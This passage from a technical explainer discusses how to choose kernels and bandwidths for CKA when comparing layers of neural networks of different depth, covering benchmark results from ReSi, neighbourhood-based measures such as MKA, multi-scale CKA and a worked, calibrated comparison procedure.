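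A disagreement between kernels is therefore a reason to examine the inputs. If it disappears when the dominant inputs are left out, as in the large ResNets, the linear ranking depended on a few inputs and is weak evidence about the rest. If it remains and neighbour overlap agrees with the narrow kernel, as in ResNet-152, the networks probably differ in when they form broad groups and when they form fine ones. If the Gaussian scores barely exceed their chance level, there may be too little for the narrow kernel to measure.

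A disagreement between kernels is not enough to show that two layers are related nonlinearly. In the example above, each layer has a single neuron, and the scores differ only because the kernels weight distances differently. In the Transformers, rescaling individual neurons alone removed most of the gap between linear CKA and RBF CKA at c = 0.4.

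## Choosing a kernel and bandwidth when no correct answer is known

Nobody knows the true similarity between layer 6 of a 12-layer network and layer 20 of a 48-layer one, so researchers can't choose the kernel or bandwidth whose score comes closest to it. Someone choosing a kernel for a classifier can check the choice against the labels, as Cortes and colleagues did. For comparing layers, researchers rely instead on rules of thumb, a mathematical bound, statistical tests and benchmarks in which part of the answer is known.

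### The median rule

The usual rule sets σ to the median distance between inputs (c = 1). Alvarez traces it to a test of independence that Gretton and colleagues published in 2008. The test computes HSIC for the real pairing of inputs and compares it with the values expected if the two sets of variables were unrelated, which can be estimated by shuffling the pairs. The shuffled values come from the same kernel, so the test remains valid at any bandwidth chosen without looking at the pairing. A poor bandwidth only makes the test more likely to miss a dependence, so a rough rule is good enough. With CKA, however, the score itself is the result, and it changes with the bandwidth.

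The median rule gives a typical pair of inputs a kernel value of about 0.61, away from both 0 and 1, but it does not optimise anything. It works well if the differences of interest are about as large as typical distances between inputs, and badly if they are much smaller.

Islam, Liu and Sarkar (2025) give an example of the second case in *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment*. They placed 1,000 points along a spiral and 1,000 along an S-shaped curve, in the same order, then distorted the S until it overlapped itself and the order was lost. With σ set to the median, some of the overlapping curves had a higher RBF CKA score with the spiral than the undistorted S did. With a smaller bandwidth, the undistorted S scored highest. The spiral and the S share only the order of their points, so this is a failure of the median rule only if that order is what matters.

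The bandwidth depends on how the kernel is written as well as on the rule used to set it. Writing the kernel as exp(−γd²) and setting γ to 1/m², where m is the median distance, gives c = 0.71 instead of 1.

### One bandwidth per layer or one for both

Kornblith et al. and Alvarez computed the median distance separately in each representation, so multiplying all of a layer's activations by a constant does not change the score. Yashwante and Yu instead computed one bandwidth from the distances in both representations together. They first scaled every activation vector to length 1, which keeps the two sets of distances in a similar range.

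Without such scaling, a pooled bandwidth can be misleading. Suppose four inputs have activations (−3, −1, 1, 3) in one layer and (−30, −10, 10, 30) in another. The layers differ only in scale, and with separate medians RBF CKA is 1 at any c. The pooled median is 13, which is wide for the first layer and narrow for the second, and RBF CKA drops to 0.76.

Separate medians have a different problem, because the median can be a distance within groups in one layer and between groups in another. Suppose a layer of the shallow network sorts images into two tight groups in a 60:40 ratio. Its median is then a distance within groups, as with a 60:40 split of the brain scans. If a late layer of the deep network sorts the same images into ten tight classes of equal size, 90% of pairs come from different classes, so its median is a distance between classes. At c = 0.4, the kernel then compares fine detail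 in the shallow network's layer with class membership in the deep network's layer.

For networks of different depth, a separate median for each layer is the safer default, because activations can grow or shrink with depth while the arrangement of the inputs stays the same. Reporting a low percentile of each layer's distances, as a fraction of that layer's median, would reveal the mismatch in the second example.

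### An upper limit from eccentricity

Alvarez advises keeping c below the eccentricity ρ, but this sets only an upper limit, which extreme inputs can make very loose. An eccentricity of 25 permits c = 20, but at that bandwidth two inputs separated by the median distance have a kernel value of 0.999, so the kernel is practically linear for most pairs.

The limit also changes with the inputs. In Alvarez's experiments, datasets with more attributes tended to give lower eccentricities at the same network width. The correlation between number of attributes and eccentricity was between −0.33 and −0.38 for the six classification datasets and between −0.80 and −0.85 for the six regression datasets. The same bandwidth can therefore be inside the limit on one dataset and outside it on another.

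### Maximising the power of a test

Another approach is to choose the bandwidth that makes an independence test most likely to detect a relation. With many inputs, this mostly means maximising

HSIC(K, L) / s

where s is the standard deviation of the HSIC estimate over repeated samples of inputs. The approach suits a scientist who wants to know whether two variables are related at all. Two trained networks that process the same photographs almost always are, and the useful question is how closely.

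The most detectable relation between two layers can be a weak one. Suppose that at c = 2 two layers score 0.30, with a chance level of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.01. At c = 0.3 they score 0.52, with a chance level of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.0005. The first score is 25 standard deviations above chance and the second is 40. Choosing the score that is the most standard deviations above chance would select c = 0.3, where the score exceeds chance by only 0.02.

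The best bandwidth also differs from one pair of layers to the next. A heatmap that used the best bandwidth for each pair would have a different kernel in every cell, so its scores could not be ranked. Choosing the bandwidth would also require a separate set of inputs, because tuning and testing on the same inputs produces too many false detections.

### Tuning on the layer-matching test

The layer-matching test is closer to comparing networks of different depth. In Kornblith and colleagues' results, c = 0.4 and c = 0.8 were almost tied on small convolutional networks, and c = 0.4 was best on Transformers. Choosing the bandwidth with the most correct matches assumes that each layer's best match is the layer in the same position, which is reasonable for networks that differ only in their random seed.

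A kernel can score well on this test by being sensitive to anything the seeds share, whether or not training produced it. For example, image resolution changes at the same layers in every copy of a convolutional network, so a kernel sensitive to little else could still match many layers correctly. A kernel can also score worse because it is sensitive to real differences between seeds, such as the different dominant images in large ResNets.

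With a 12-layer and a 48-layer network, one can run the test only within each depth. If c = 0.8 works best for the shallow networks and c = 0.4 for the deep ones, the test does not show which bandwidth to use across depths. It is more useful as a minimum requirement, because a bandwidth that fails to match layers between two seeds of the same network is unlikely to match them between different networks.

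### What the ReSi benchmark tests

*ReSi* checks similarity measures against outside evidence. It covers 24 measures, 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs (such as networks of papers that cite one another). Its six tests are:

| Test | What the measure compares | What a good measure should do |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Networks that differ only in seed | Give lower similarity to pairs with a larger accuracy gap |
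| Output | The same networks | Give lower similarity to pairs whose predictions differ more |
| Random labels | Groups trained with different shares of random labels | Rate networks in the same group as more similar |
| Shortcuts | Groups whose training data contained an artificial clue to the label, reliable to different degrees | The same |
| Augmentation | Groups trained with different amounts of image or text alteration | The same |
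| Layer order | Layers of one network | Give lower similarity to layers further apart |

The accuracy and output tests usually use ten networks, which form 45 pairs, and the result is a rank correlation. The three group tests use the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every pair from the same group scores higher than every pair from different groups.

Linear CKA ranked first among the 24 measures on text, eighth on images and 11th on graphs. No measure did well everywhere. For the layer-order test, which bears most directly on depth, *ReSi* reports the correlation between the similarity of layers and their closeness in three example networks. Linear CKA reached 0.96 for BERT, 0.89 for a graph network and 0.87 for ResNet18. Distance correlation, which has no bandwidth, reached 0.98, 0.99 and 0.97. Procrustes did as well on BERT and the graph network but reached only 0.55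 on ResNet18.

These results are of limited use for choosing a bandwidth because *ReSi* does not vary the measures' parameters. Apart from the layer-order test, it also compares only last hidden layers, always between networks of the same architecture. Its designers acknowledge that they cannot fully control what a network learns, so two networks in the same group may still differ internally.

### Linear and RBF CKA on ReSi

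In *From Layers to Networks*, Khandait and Gerken (2026) added RBF CKA to the benchmark. The table shows how many combinations of network and dataset each kernel had the higher correlation on. The output test has two versions, one based on predicted probabilities and one on how often two networks choose different classes.

| Test | Linear higher | RBF higher |
|---|---|---|
| Images, accuracy | 4 | 3 |
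| Images, probabilities | 5 | 2 |
| Images, chosen classes | 4 | 3 |
| Text, accuracy | 6 | 0 |
| Text, probabilities | 4 | 2 |
| Text, chosen classes | 4 | 2 |
| Graphs, accuracy (one tie) | 4 | 4 |

Linear CKA is clearly better only on text, and even there the better kernel can change between closely related networks. With BERT on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the correlation with differences in chosen classes was −0.01 for linear CKA and 0.54 for RBF CKA. With ALBERT, a smaller variant of BERT, it was 0.57 for linear CKA and 0.13 for RBF CKA.

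Most of the image results are too weak to distinguish between the kernels. With 45 pairs, a correlation must reach about 0.3 to be significant at the 5% level, and in the accuracy test linear CKA reached that level for only one of seven image networks.

Results on the group tests were also mixed. RBF CKA was better than linear CKA at recognising augmentation in a graph network (0.96 against 0.75) and worse in ResNet18 (0.65 against 0.90). Its largest lead was on shortcuts in BERT (1.00 against 0.38), but a difference in set-up between Khandait and Gerken's tests and the original benchmark is a more likely cause than the kernel. All seven measures that Khandait and Gerken added scored at least 0.96 on that test, while none of the measures with scores from the original benchmark exceeded 0.64.

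Khandait and Gerken do not state their bandwidth. Islam and colleagues tried three bandwidths on the image networks, the median distance and two smaller values. The table shows their results averaged over seven networks and includes two measures based on nearest neighbours, kCKA and MKA.

| Measure | Accuracy | Output probabilities | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.89 |
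| RBF CKA, median | −0.01 | 0.06 | 0.87 |
| RBF CKA, smaller | −0.01 | 0.04 | 0.92 |
| RBF CKA, smallest | −0.05 | −0.09 | 0.78 |
| kCKA | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| MKA | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.89 |

On average, none of the CKA scores tracked differences in accuracy, so the accuracy test gives no reason to prefer any bandwidth. The random-label test did distinguish between bandwidths, but the best one depended on the architecture. On three ResNets, the smallest bandwidth averaged 0.72, while all the other measures in the table scored 1.00. On two vision transformers, it averaged 0.87, compared with 0.73 for linear CKA.

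### Kernels that adapt to local density

A single σ treats crowded and sparse regions alike. At a given bandwidth, an input in a dense cluster may have hundreds of close neighbours while an isolated one has none. Manifold-approximated kernel alignment (MKA), which Islam and colleagues proposed, gives every input its own scale. It borrows the kernel from UMAP, a method for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions. For each of the k nearest neighbours x′ of an input x, the kernel value is

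exp( −(d(x, x′) − r) / s )

where d is the distance, r is the distance from x to its nearest neighbour, and s is a scale chosen so that each row of the matrix has the same sum, D. All other entries in the row are 0. MKA centres only the rows, and because they all have the same sum, the score simplifies to

( ΣKL − D² ) / √( (ΣK² − D²)(ΣL² − D²) )

Each Σ is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of two matrices. The matrices need not be symmetric, since x can be among the nearest neighbours of x′ when x′ is not among those of x.

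MKA replaces the bandwidth with the number of neighbours, k, which seems easier to choose. Islam and colleagues placed 500 points on five concentric rings and merged the rings one at a time, so a good measure should show less similarity to the original after each merger. MKA ranked the stages correctly at every k they tried. RBF CKA failed at the median bandwidth but did well at a smaller one. On the image networks in *ReSi*, the average MKA correlation with output probabilities stayed between 0.16 and 0.17 at four values of k.

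kCKA is a simpler version that keeps the Gaussian kernel but sets it to 0 outside each input's k nearest neighbours, with σ equal to the median of the remaining distances. It ranked the rings correctly only at small k. Centred kernel nearest-neighbour alignment (CKNNA), which *Sensorimotor Alignment* (2026) adapts to compare robots' sensory inputs with their movements, keeps only pairs that are neighbours in both representations.

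Across *ReSi*, MKA had the best average rank on images, CKA was best on text, and the local measures were about level on graphs. MKA showed much less block structure than RBF CKA in a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. One would expect this if a few dominant images cause the block, because in MKA a distant image can affect only its own row and those of its few neighbours.

The adaptation also discards differences in scale. MKA does not change if one layer spreads a class over ten times the distance that another does, as long as each image keeps the same neighbours at the same relative distances. MKA also barely reflects the broad arrangement of groups. It is useful for finding which inputs a network treats as near-duplicates, but would be a poor choice for finding the depth at which animals separate from artefacts.

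### Multi-scale CKA

Khandait and Gerken combine scales by turning a Gram matrix into a random walk between inputs. They rescale the centred matrix and add a constant:

P = 11ᵀ/n + α · HKH

The constant α is small enough that no entry of P is negative, and each row sums to 1, so the entries can serve as the probabilities of stepping from one input to another. Pᵗ gives the probabilities for t steps. Multi-scale CKA compares Pᵗ for two layers, and is the same as ordinary CKA when t = 1.

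The effect of t is easy to work out. Rows and columns of HKH sum to 0, so all the mixed products disappear when P is multiplied by itself:

Pᵗ = 11ᵀ/n + αᵗ · (HKH)ᵗ

Centring removes the first term. The remaining matrix has the same components as the original, with each variance λ replaced by λᵗ, so raising t gives large components more weight. If a layer has one component of variance 3 and ten of variance 1, the large one supplies 47% of the sum of squared entries at t = 1 and 89% at t = 2. Multi-scale CKA can therefore move towards coarser structure but not finer, and it worsens the linear kernel's dependence on a few directions.

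Its gains on *ReSi* were small. In the accuracy test, it raised the correlation from 0.36 to 0.38 for ResNet18 and from 0.16 to 0.18 for ResNet101. Khandait and Gerken had mixed it with ordinary CKA, giving ordinary CKA two thirds of the weight.

Another of their measures, alternating-diffusion CKA (AD-CKA), multiplies the matrices P of several layers and compares the products. It gives one score for two whole networks, so comparing a 12-layer network with a 48-layer one no longer requires a search over 576 pairs of layers. But the score does not show which layers correspond, and researchers must choose which layers to multiply. For BERT, Khandait and Gerken used five layers spread through the network in the accuracy test and only the last two in the output test. They used at most eight layers per network because long products approach a matrix of equal entries.

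The results in the accuracy test depended heavily on the dataset. SST-2 contains film reviews.

| Network | SST-2, linear CKA | SST-2, AD-CKA | MNLI, linear CKA | MNLI, AD-CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.06 | 0.43 | 0.18 | −0.09 |
| ALBERT | 0.66 | 0.14 | 0.17 | −0.25 |
| SmolLM2 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.02 |

AD-CKA improved on linear CKA for two of the three networks on SST-2 and for none on MNLI. It did better on the hardest tests in Ding and colleagues' benchmark, where it raised the rank correlation from 0.23 to 0.41 for antonyms and from 0.12 to 0.20 for numerical reasoning. These gains are more convincing because AD-CKA used all eight layers of a smaller BERT, so they did not depend on a choice of layers.

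### Trying many bandwidths and reporting one

Each new kernel or parameter gives a researcher another chance to find a pleasing result. Ordinary RBF CKA often gives its highest score at the narrowest bandwidth tried, where almost any two layers score close to 1. Calibrating each bandwidth separately does not fully solve the problem. If a researcher tests two unrelated layers at six bandwidths, with a 5% false positive rate at each, the probability of at least one false positive is up to 30%.

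The permutation method in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* can correct for selecting the highest score across six bandwidths, as it does for a search over layers. One applies each shuffle at all six bandwidths and records the highest score. The scores must be comparable across bandwidths, which one can achieve, for example, by expressing each score in standard deviations above its own chance level.

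Calibration does not prevent selective reporting of rankings, because both candidates may be well above chance. Suppose layers 20 and 24 of the deep network match layer 6 of the shallow one equally well, so sampling noise decides which ranks first. If six bandwidths behave like three independent comparisons, the probability that layer 20 ranks first at one or more bandwidths is 7/8. A paper that reported only such a bandwidth would appear to show that layer 20 is the better match.

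The remedy is to choose the main measure in advance and show the others as well. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026), a study of language model representations, uses debiased CKA as its main measure, repeats the analysis with the overlap of each input's 10 nearest neighbours, and finds the same main trends. The paper also shows that ordinary CKA would have been a poor choice, because adding random noise or shuffling one of the Gram matrices raised its score.

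### A worked procedure for 12 and 48 layers

Suppose two image classifiers, one with 12 layers and one with 48, process the same 2,000 test photographs. These numbers are illustrative.

1. State the question. For example, which part of the deep network groups images most like layer 6 of the shallow one? Neighbouring layers are often too similar to rank, so compare three bands of the deep network: early (layers 9–16), middle (21–28) and late (37–44). Averaging over each band also avoids picking the best of many layers.

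2. Fix the kernels before computing any scores. Use debiased RBF CKA at c = 0.5, with a separate median for each layer, as the main measure, since the question is about groups of similar images. Add debiased linear CKA for the broad arrangement and the overlap of 10 nearest neighbours as a check that needs no bandwidth.

3. Sweep c over 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4. Measure the eccentricity too. If it is 3, the score at c = 4 will mostly repeat the linear one and does not count as separate support.

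4. Calibrate at every c. Shuffle the images of one network 500 times, using the same shuffle for all layers and bandwidths, and recompute the band averages each time. Keep the uncalibrated scores as well, because subtracting different thresholds can itself change a ranking.

5. Remove extreme inputs and repeat. Decide on the rule beforehand, such as leaving out the 40 images that lie furthest from the average in either network. Remove the same images from every layer.

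6. Resample the inputs. Draw 1,000 random halves of the remaining images and count how often each band comes first. Draw them without replacement, because a repeated image is a perfect near-duplicate of itself in both networks and raises the score, especially at small c. If possible, repeat the comparison with other training seeds, since resampling images says nothing about variation between networks.

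7. Compare the result with a functional test. Train a linear classifier on each layer and check how often it makes the same prediction as the one trained on layer 6. This matters because linear CKA can miss the loss of small components that a classifier uses, as Ding and colleagues found in BERT.

8. Report which rankings survive, with the scores at every bandwidth.

The results might look like this, with calibrated scores for the early, middle and late bands in that order:

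| Measure | All 2,000 images | Without the 40 extreme images | Middle band first in resamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.71, 0.74, 0.78 | 0.58, 0.69, 0.55 | 97% |
| RBF CKA, c = 2 | 0.66, 0.72, 0.73 | 0.57, 0.68, 0.54 | 97% |
| RBF CKA, c = 1 | 0.55, 0.66, 0.58 | 0.54, 0.66, 0.51 | 98% |
| RBF CKA, c = 0.5 | 0.41, 0.52, 0.37 | 0.41, 0.52, 0.36 | 95% |
| RBF CKA, c = 0.25 | 0.02, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.02, 0.02, 0.01 | 41% |
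| Neighbour overlap | 0.19, 0.27, 0.16 | 0.19, 0.27, 0.16 | 99% |

With all the images included, the late band ranks first under linear CKA and the widest Gaussian kernel, but that ranking disappears when 40 of the images are removed. The middle band scores higher than the early one under every measure except RBF CKA at c = 0.25, where the scores barely exceed chance and can't support a ranking. If the linear classifiers agree with layer 6 on 82% of images in the middle band, 71% in the early band and 74% in the late band, the functional test also favours the middle band.

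The researcher can then report that layer 6 groups ordinary images most like the middle layers of the deep network do, and that a few extreme images make it look more like the late layers. The results do not identify which layer within the middle band is the closest match. They also do not show how much more similar one band is to layer 6 than another is, because the size of the gap changes with c.

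If the linear kernel had still ranked the late band first after the extreme images were removed, while c = 0.5 and neighbour overlap ranked the middle band first, the researcher should have reported both rankings, because averaging them would have hidden the difference.
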